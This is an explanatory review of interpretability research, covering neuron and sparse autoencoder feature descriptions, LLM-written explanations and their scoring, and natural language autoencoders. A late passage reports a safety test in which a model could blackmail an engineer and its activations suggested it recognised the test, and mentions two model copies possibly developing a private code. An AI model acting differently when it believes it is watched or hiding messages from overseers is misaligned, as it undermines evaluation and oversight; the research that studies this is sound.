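A difference between two datasets may also be partly due to chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from examples, then scored the descriptions. On one of their measures, the ten best-scoring features on two general collections of web text overlapped less than chance would predict. Differences in topic can't easily explain this, because both collections cover a broad range of web pages. The ranking was about as unstable when they drew different examples from the same collection. Anyone comparing datasets should therefore first repeat the test with fresh examples from one dataset, to see how much the result varies within it.

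No dataset contains every possible input. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much this matters. They used gradient ascent to find the input vector that most strongly activated each of 924 neurons in BERT's layer outputs, without requiring the vector to match a real word. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best single word for each neuron averaged 1.28, about 3 percent as much.

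Baeumel and colleagues conclude that no word can faithfully represent what such a neuron encodes. However, they compared those vectors only with single words, and a whole sentence might activate a neuron much more. The experiment shows that a neuron's top example can be far below its theoretical maximum, but a description of how the neuron behaves on real text doesn't have to cover those vectors, because BERT never receives them when it reads text.

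### Weaker activations with a different meaning

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 channel that responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A page showing only its top 15 images would make it look like a winter sports detector and leave out the dogs. Another channel responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels.

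They propose replacing the single label with a weighted sum of concepts. Their description of the snow channel starts

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

Each explanation combines up to ten concepts, each with a weight. The predicted activation on a new image is the sum of each weight multiplied by the probability that the image shows that concept. The weights are fitted to the neuron's activations on every image, strong or weak. This can represent a neuron with two roles, though ten weighted concepts are harder to keep in mind than one label.

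Weaker activations may also represent a looser version of the same idea. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations of one feature nearly all came from mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations also came from other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent its confidence or how central an example is, or that the sparse autoencoder might have separated the concepts imperfectly. They also suggest that their description of the feature might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at lower activations.

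The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming this feature after the bridge. It estimates, from a published graph read by eye, that the label fits less than 10 percent of the feature's activations. The model that Anthropic used as a judge rated the typical text where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. The post suggests showing what share of the activations each group of examples represents, as the middle column of the table above does.

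Sampling from the whole range means more examples to read, which can get expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the cost with importance sampling, which picks the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the bias this introduces. This cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 30. With this and other savings, a study of descriptions of vision neurons cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

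A quicker check is to compare a neuron's top activations with its median activation. If the top activations are only slightly higher, the neuron may not respond selectively to anything, and whatever the strongest examples have in common may be a coincidence. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the ratio of top to median activation to filter examples before describing a neuron. The exact cut-off hardly affected its results, so the filter mostly saves work.

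### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A description can be wrong in two directions, and top examples are poor at revealing either. Treat the neuron as a detector of whatever the description names. Its precision is the share of its firings that fit the description, and its recall is the share of fitting inputs on which it fires:

precision = fitting inputs that fire / all inputs that fire

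recall = fitting inputs that fire / all fitting inputs

In the worked example, "fires on A" fits all 20 of the top examples, but its precision is 10 percent because it is too narrow and leaves out B. A description that is too broad has low recall. For example, if a neuron fires on the year 2000 but not on other years, "fires on years" fits all of its examples. You can't find the mistake from a list of firings because the other years aren't on it.

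Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL covered some words that didn't make the neurons fire and missed others that did. They picked 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent with the best-scoring descriptions. For each neuron, they tested sentences containing words that fit the description and searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired on 64 percent of the words that fit its description, and only 50 percent of the words that made it fire fit the description.

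One neuron was described as "years, specifically four-digit years", but it fired on 1959 in one sentence and not on 2003 in another. A neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

These descriptions had scored well because the original test used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "2000 and 2001". If one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05 percent, so the faulty description will nearly always pass.

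The remedy is to write near-miss inputs, which differ slightly from the top examples or fit the description in a new way. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated one form of this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones, without describing the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it, a measure close to recall.

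They applied this to features from Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Annotators compared 62 of the failed texts with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine ones, which suggests that the misses were mostly real.

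These figures suggest that most well-described features are fairly reliable. But the researchers started with 10,000 features and kept only 2,061. They dropped rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, so the remaining features may be mainly the simpler ones.

Precision and recall depend on what the test set contains. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. On their test set it scored above 0.95 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. When they counted all its firings, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they had barely affected the score. Looking at these errors showed that "titles" was a better description than "paper titles".

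### Causes that occur together

The examples at the top of a ranking often share several features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports. They then averaged each neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token in the vocabulary, which uses far more text than a list of top examples. Most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport. The exception was the neuron for hockey players, which appeared to respond to Canada.

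Suppose all 20 of a neuron's top texts mention both hockey and Canada. The neuron might respond to hockey, to Canada, to either one, or only to the combination. More texts that mention both won't distinguish these possibilities, but a text about hockey in Sweden and another about farming in Canada can.

| If the neuron responds to | Hockey in Sweden | Farming in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey | fires | silent |
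| Canada | silent | fires |
| Either one | fires | fires |
| Only the two together | silent | silent |

A neuron that adds up evidence is especially easy to misread. If hockey alone produces an activation of 3, Canada alone produces 3, and both together produce 6, the top-ranked texts will contain both, and a reader could conclude that the neuron requires the combination. The Pythia neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this, since several ways of saying "for example" activated it most strongly in combination.

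Sparse probing has a similar weakness when the test set is badly chosen. A researcher looking for a neuron for politicians could compare politicians' names with random words, but might find a neuron that responds to any person's name. Comparing politicians with other people avoids this, but the researcher might still find a neuron that responds to politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a fixed method for choosing the comparison, because the right one depends on which alternatives a researcher wants to rule out.

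### Strongly negative activations

Showing only the examples with the highest activations also leaves out strongly negative ones, which can occur in gated neurons and in the numbers of BERT's sentence vector. This omits little for neurons in the Pythia models, because their activation function, GELU, is a smooth version of ReLU that never goes below about −0.17.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at how often words occurred in sentences at different points along a neuron's range. As the activation rose, words became rarer about as often as they became more common. A ranking of the most positive sentences would show only the words that became more common, although the negative end was just as informative. A simple case is Dalvi and colleagues' verb neuron, which has present-tense verbs at one end and past-tense verbs at the other. Showing the lowest activations next to the highest ones fixes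 this and takes almost no extra work.

### Effects on the output

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose effect on the output would be hard to guess from their top examples. These neurons always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, so their examples would all show full stops and similar marks. The researchers multiplied the neurons' output weights by the model's vocabulary matrix and found that the neurons made most capitalised words more likely and most lower-case words less likely. The lower-case words that gained most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help write web addresses.

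Switching off one neuron that responded to French raised loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the Pythia model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2 percent in the one with 6.9 billion. The strongest examples for the two neurons could be equally convincing, even though the smaller model depends far more on its neuron.

Huang and colleagues tested a more specific claim, that a neuron carries the concept in its description to the output. The model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and the same prompt with other years. They ran the model on a prompt with one year, but replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation from a prompt with another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested worked this way. These neurons may still play a role, since other neurons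 may hold the same information, but the result is evidence against any one of them being the place where the model stores the year.

### When the strongest examples are enough

Top examples are good evidence for the modest claim that a neuron responds strongly to a certain kind of input. Researchers can also use them to form hypotheses quickly, as they did for the curve detectors.

The main argument for relying on top examples is that strong activations matter most. An MLP neuron has twice the effect on the model at an activation of 8 as it does at 4. Templeton and colleagues make this argument about the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also point out that setting very weak feature activations to zero can make features more specific with little loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activations. A reply to the critical post about the bridge feature accepts that weak activations have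 some effect, but proposes weighting each activation by its strength when judging how well a label fits.

This argument holds for single firings, but it doesn't show what a neuron does overall, because weak firings may be far more common. In the worked example, the A firings add up to 8 million units of activation and the B firings to 36 million. Weighting firings by strength raises A's share from 10 to 18 percent, so "fires on A" still leaves out most of the neuron's activity.

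Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect in ResNet-50 comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off each channel in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26 percent of its total effect, the top tenth of images for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent. Each of the top 15 images had about nine times the effect of an average image, but there are too few such strong activations to account for most of a channel's effect.

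The measurement may exaggerate the importance of weak activations. It counts helpful and harmful changes alike, so small disturbances add up over thousands of images. Switching a channel off also removes its background activity on ordinary images, and the rest of the network may be adapted to that activity. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most inputs, so its strong activations could account for a larger share of its effect. The argument about strength is therefore more convincing for these features than for ordinary neurons in vision networks.

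A description based on top examples is also safer when people use only high activations. Suppose someone uses the neuron in the worked example to build an alarm for A. An alarm that goes off above 10 will almost never react to B, but it will miss 98 percent of A. Lowering the threshold to 7 catches 84 percent of A, and only about 1.4 percent of the alarms are false. The top 20 examples all exceed 12, so they don't show that 7 is a good threshold. Finding it requires labelled examples from the middle of the range.

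## Descriptions of neurons written by language models, 2022–2026

Language models have far too many neurons for people to read examples for each one. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the version with 70 billion weights has about 2.3 million. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues had an expert describe 100 neurons by hand, which took about 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, describing every neuron in the smaller model would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

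Researchers therefore began to automate the reading as well, starting with vision models. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, presented a system called MILAN. It takes the image regions where a neuron is most active and looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | regions) − log p(d)

MILAN scores a description higher if it suits the neuron's regions and lower if it would suit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for one neuron's regions and 0.1 in general, while "dog snouts" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. MILAN picks "dog snouts" because it is 50 times as likely as usual, while "animals", though likelier overall, is only twice as likely as usual. Unlike Network Dissection, which could only choose from a fixed list of labelled concepts, MILAN can write any phrase, but it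 first had to be trained on thousands of descriptions written by people.

### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and to test the descriptions.

1. Explain. Show GPT-4 the texts that activate the neuron most, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short description.
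2. Simulate. Give GPT-4 the description and some other texts, without their activations, and have it predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulated activation is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each. If it assigns 50 percent to 6 and 50 percent to 8, the simulated activation is 7.
3. Score. Calculate the correlation between the simulated activations, s, and the real ones, a:

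score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the actual and simulated activations. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the simulation does not help predict the actual ones.

Here is an example with five tokens and two competing descriptions of the same neuron.

| | The | river | flooded | the | bank |
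|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Simulated from "rivers and their surroundings" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulated from "floods and other disasters" | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Each row has an average of 3, and its squared differences from that average add up to 68, so the denominator is 68 for both descriptions. For the description about rivers, the numerator is 9 + 35 + 3 + 9 + 0 = 56, which gives a score of 56/68, or 0.82. For the description about floods, the numerator is 9 − 7 − 7 + 9 + 0 = 4, which gives a score of 0.06. Halving every simulated value would not change either score, because correlation measures how closely the patterns match and ignores the overall size of the activations.

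Most of the scores were low. The average was 0.151, and Choi and colleagues note that in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. More than 1,000 neurons, well under 1 percent of the total, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the simulation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and 0.15 to about 2 percent. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly, but it released all of them, along with the code and an online viewer for looking up a neuron's activations and description.

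A low score may mean that the description is bad, that GPT-4 simulated a good description badly, or that no short phrase can cover what the neuron does. GPT-4's writing was part of the problem, since people wrote better descriptions. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They also rose with more capable describers and with different activation functions in the model under study. However, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of teaching notes, scores fell sharply as the model under study got larger, which was discouraging because the aim was to understand models much larger than GPT-2.

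Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search selects for high scores, this result shows that such directions exist, but not that GPT-2 makes any special use of them.

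### False positives, false negatives and causes

Huang and colleagues tested these descriptions as strict claims. Even among the highest-scoring descriptions, they found many false positives (inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron) and many false negatives (inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the description). They also found little or no support for the causal claim that the described concept affects the model's output through the neuron.

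GPT-4 was only summarising what some texts had in common, and "years" can be a useful summary even if the neuron ignores a few years. But people usually want to use a description, for example to find every neuron involved in a behaviour or to switch one off. Errors matter a great deal to someone searching for neurons, while someone switching one off mostly needs the causal claim to be true. The correlation score is a poor guide to both, because its few test texts seldom contain near misses and it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

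### Cheaper scoring

Simulation is also slow, because a large model has to predict the neuron's activation on every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced several tests that need less compute. A language model still writes each description from activating texts with the active tokens marked, so the main change is in the scoring.

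In detection scoring, a language model reads a description and a mixture of texts, then picks the texts that should activate the feature. For 25 texts of 64 tokens each, detection requires 25 yes-or-no answers, while simulation requires 1,600 numbers, one per token. If five of ten texts activate a feature, and the model picks four of those and one of the others, it has classified eight texts correctly.

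Detection doesn't check which token activates the feature, or how strongly. A variant called fuzzing partly addresses this by marking some tokens in each text and asking whether they are the ones that activate the feature. As with simulation, a description that is too broad can easily pass both tests if the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random.

### Describers trained for the job

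Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reduced the cost of both describing and scoring. They described every MLP neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Because these neurons are gated, each got one description for its highest activations and another for its lowest. One neuron's highest activations came from phrases like "east coast", and its lowest from places in the north-west of the United States.

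The describer model saw 10 to 20 of the texts that most activated the neuron, drawn from a million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text. Bills and colleagues had listed every token with its activation, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues left the text intact and put brackets around the most active tokens, which led to higher scores.

The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the examples included a legal notice in capitals, a Russian answer about data, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced these five candidates, given here in shortened form:

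| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Asking the describer for only one description would probably have produced a useless one. The average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates, but with diminishing returns. Asking the describer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became more alike.

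Scoring so many candidates requires a fast simulator, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly from a description. They also trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions, using the best of 50 for each of 2,000 neurons. The untrained describer needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's best of 50. The final database contains the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron and cost about $21,000 in total, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

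Choi and colleagues then compared the automatic descriptions with the expert's on 100 neurons, using new texts. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, although the expert could also see the scores and try again. The simulator had learned from automatic descriptions and might have favoured them, so they repeated the comparison with a larger simulator that had no such training. The automatic descriptions then averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

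This is good evidence that a cheap describer can match a person who has a few minutes per neuron, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because 20 of the 25 texts in each test were top-activating ones, which can leave out most of what a neuron responds to. Choi and colleagues found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the company Goodfire cited predictive automated descriptions in late 2026 as evidence that neurons are readable.

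### Describing what a feature does to the output

A language model that sees only the texts that activate a neuron has no information about what happens after the neuron fires, so its description would miss the effect of neurons like the end-of-sentence neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the describer evidence about a feature's effects on the model's output. Their VocabProj method multiplies the feature's output vector by the model's vocabulary matrix, much as Geva and colleagues had done, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. TokenChange steers the feature while the model processes ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods give the describer a list of tokens instead of activating texts.

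The researchers checked whether text that matched a description activated the feature, and whether steering the feature produced text that matched the description. Descriptions based on output evidence did better on the steering test than descriptions based on examples, and descriptions that combined the two sources did best on both tests. Using both sources seems the natural way to describe a neuron, since what activates it and what it does are separate facts.

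### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can't describe a polysemantic neuron well. If a neuron responds to both song lyrics and software errors, the describer has to choose one or write something vague enough to cover both. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o reads the top-activating texts, with active tokens marked, and writes long descriptions that include every plausible pattern. It then splits these into sentences with one condition each. A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites one sentence from each group over up to five rounds, trying eight versions per round and using the simulation score as feedback.

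Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B ended up with about five descriptions each, and neurons in two smaller models had between two and three. The rewriting raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619.

That gain is relative to the same system without rewriting. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with those from Choi and colleagues' method only through examples, so it is unclear how much the extra descriptions help. The system also rewrites descriptions to raise the same score that is used to evaluate them. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

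I would be more cautious still about the counts.

NeuronScope clusters sentences that GPT-4o wrote, not the activations themselves, so a neuron with several descriptions doesn't necessarily have several meanings. One neuron's top texts named American university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so the descriptions look more like uncertainty about how broad the neuron is than three separate roles.

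### Describing features without examples

The next two methods describe features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the model's activations when it is active. Adding this vector to the activations steers the model towards the feature, and a language model may be able to describe the effect in its output.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used steering to describe features in models that combine an image network with a language model. They gave the model a blank white image instead of example images, added one feature's direction inside the image network, and asked the model what it saw. In another version, they steered the feature while showing the model the five images that activated it most.

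Descriptions were tested by having an image generator draw pictures of them and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the feature. The figures below give the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the describer receives | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature steered | 0.675 | 0.655 |
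| Top five images, active areas highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| The same five images with the feature steered | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave worse descriptions than top images did, but combining the two gave better descriptions than top images alone. Part of the benefit may come from separating things that occur together in photographs. For one feature, the description from top images was a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering a blank image gave "thin, intertwining branches" with berries. The combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". Nguyen and colleagues had used the same ambiguity between bird and branch to argue for optimised images.

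Ferrando and colleagues also examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. When given highlighted images, the example-based method described an animal in more than 40 percent of the cases where steering had described a background. The comparison treats steering's descriptions as correct by construction, so this figure measures how often the methods disagree in this way, not how often steering is right.

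Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a language model to describe text features in *SAEVerbalizer*. They give the model a fixed instruction and add the feature's decoder direction to its activations partway through the network. They trained only the later layers, using up to 48,000 features with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. The trained model can then describe a new feature without a search through a dataset.

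A language model judged whether each new description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Training raised agreement on 1,000 unseen features from 1.6 to 52.3 percent for the largest describer, Gemma 3 27B. Its agreement was 80.5 percent on a smaller set of features that the sparse autoencoder's training had prioritised. For the smallest describer, with a billion weights, agreement on the larger set was 4 to 20 percent, depending on the layer.

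These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the Neuronpedia descriptions come from top-activating examples. Some disagreements favour the new method. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activation was always on the word "forever", which is what SAEVerbalizer wrote. Such cases are encouraging, but Meng and colleagues selected them. A describer that learns from example-based descriptions may also learn their mistakes. A test on new text meant to activate each feature would be more convincing.

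### Translating a whole activation into text

A description of one neuron is the same for every input. To find out what a model represents at a particular moment, a reader would have to combine the descriptions of thousands of active neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead translate the entire vector that a model carries for one token into text.

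Researchers don't know what such a vector encodes, so they can't grade a translation of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* instead checks whether the vector can be recovered from the translation. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study.

1. Take the vector, h, for one token from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs.
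3. Give only those paragraphs to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a vector ĥ.
4. Reward the verbaliser for text that leads to a small squared difference between h and ĥ, and train the reconstructor to reduce that difference.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of each vector was still missing from the text.

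This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. The text is readable largely because both copies were first trained on another Claude model's summaries of text passages.

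The most persuasive results are those the researchers confirmed some other way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translations mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

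In another test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the translation mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the translation, reconstructed vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" about half the time, so the translation had captured, though imperfectly, something that affected the output.

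The main weakness is that the translations contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

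People can check these claims by reading the passage, but that doesn't work for claims about what the model has inferred but not written, which is what they most want to know. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translations described the scenario as constructed. The researchers compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use to see whether such readings were meaningful. The translations suggested awareness of a test much more often in the test transcripts, and did so in only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. This supports using the translations to compare groups of transcripts, but readers still need independent evidence before trusting a single alarming sentence.

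Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted towards research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which natural language autoencoders try to describe.

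## Websites for browsing learned features, 2023–2026

Single neurons may be the wrong things to describe, because some respond to unrelated kinds of text that no short label covers. One neuron in a small model that Anthropic studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 2023, many researchers turned to learned features, which are directions that a second model finds in a network's activations, and built websites for browsing them.

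### More concepts than neurons

The main reason for the change was superposition, the suspected overlap of many concepts in fewer neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative could represent three concepts with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The value of each concept is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept's direction, or 0 if that sum is negative.

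| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that occurs alone can be recovered perfectly, two that occur together can be recovered only weakly, and all three together cancel out. So the arrangement only works if concepts are sparse, meaning that few occur at once. This seems plausible for language, since most passages contain neither Korean text nor web requests. Looking at one neuron at a time would be confusing, because the first neuron rises for A and falls for both B and C.

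Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also considered training networks without superposition, but found that neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each require a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network gets that one right and has to guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues decided to leave the network unchanged and look afterwards for directions in its activations that were easier to interpret.

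### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set, then tries to rebuild the activations from them. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of neuron activations for one token, f is the longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Wₑ and W_d are weight matrices, and bₑ and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with a length of 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

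loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps activations low, so most features are 0 on any given token.

Suppose two neurons often have the activations (3, 4) together. If the features are just the two neurons, their activations are 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the same activations with a value of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training will tend to give this combination its own feature. Many later autoencoders limit the number of active features directly. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to 0.

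### Features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and analysed one with 4,096 features most closely. They excluded 168 features that never fired in their sample and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples.

One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from 11 equal intervals spanning the whole activation range. The score, out of 14, covered how confident the rater was, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the words that the feature or neuron promoted. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about that neuron.

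This difference is large, but it comes from a single rater, who was on the team. Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, in which Claude read a description and judged whether a word was one that the feature or neuron promoted or a random one. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The features didn't capture everything in the layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provides. A much larger autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5 percent.

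One published browser had a page for every feature in 90 autoencoders. Readers could view the features in random order to get a fair sample, or choose one of 25 texts to see which features were active on each token. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as the first tool of its kind that they know of. Later sites copied much of its layout.

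### Reading a dashboard

A feature's page, or dashboard, has several panels that show different kinds of information about the feature. One of the best-studied features in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to Arabic script. It is a good example because a program can check whether a token is Arabic.

The top examples show what makes the feature fire most strongly, in this case passages in Arabic script. When Bricken and colleagues searched the neurons' top 20 examples for Arabic, they found only one passage, so someone browsing neurons would probably never have discovered that the model treats Arabic separately.

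Another panel shows samples from lower activation ranges, so readers can check whether the description still fits when the feature fires weakly. The usual method, described by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, is to divide the activations into bands and pick random texts from each. For one feature, Arabic script makes up 98 percent of the tokens where its activation is above 5, but only 25 percent of those where it is barely active.

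How much these weak activations matter depends on how common they are. The histogram plots how often each activation level occurs, usually next to the share of all tokens on which the feature fires. Overall, 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature are Arabic, although Arabic makes up only 0.13 percent of the training text.

Sites also list the words that a feature promotes and suppresses in the model's output. They calculate these lists from the feature's direction, much as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. The Arabic feature promotes Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to spell them. This calculation is close to exact in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model later layers can change the feature's effect.

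A list of similar features, which sites usually find by comparing directions, can explain apparent gaps in what a feature responds to. For example, the Arabic feature often fails to fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places.

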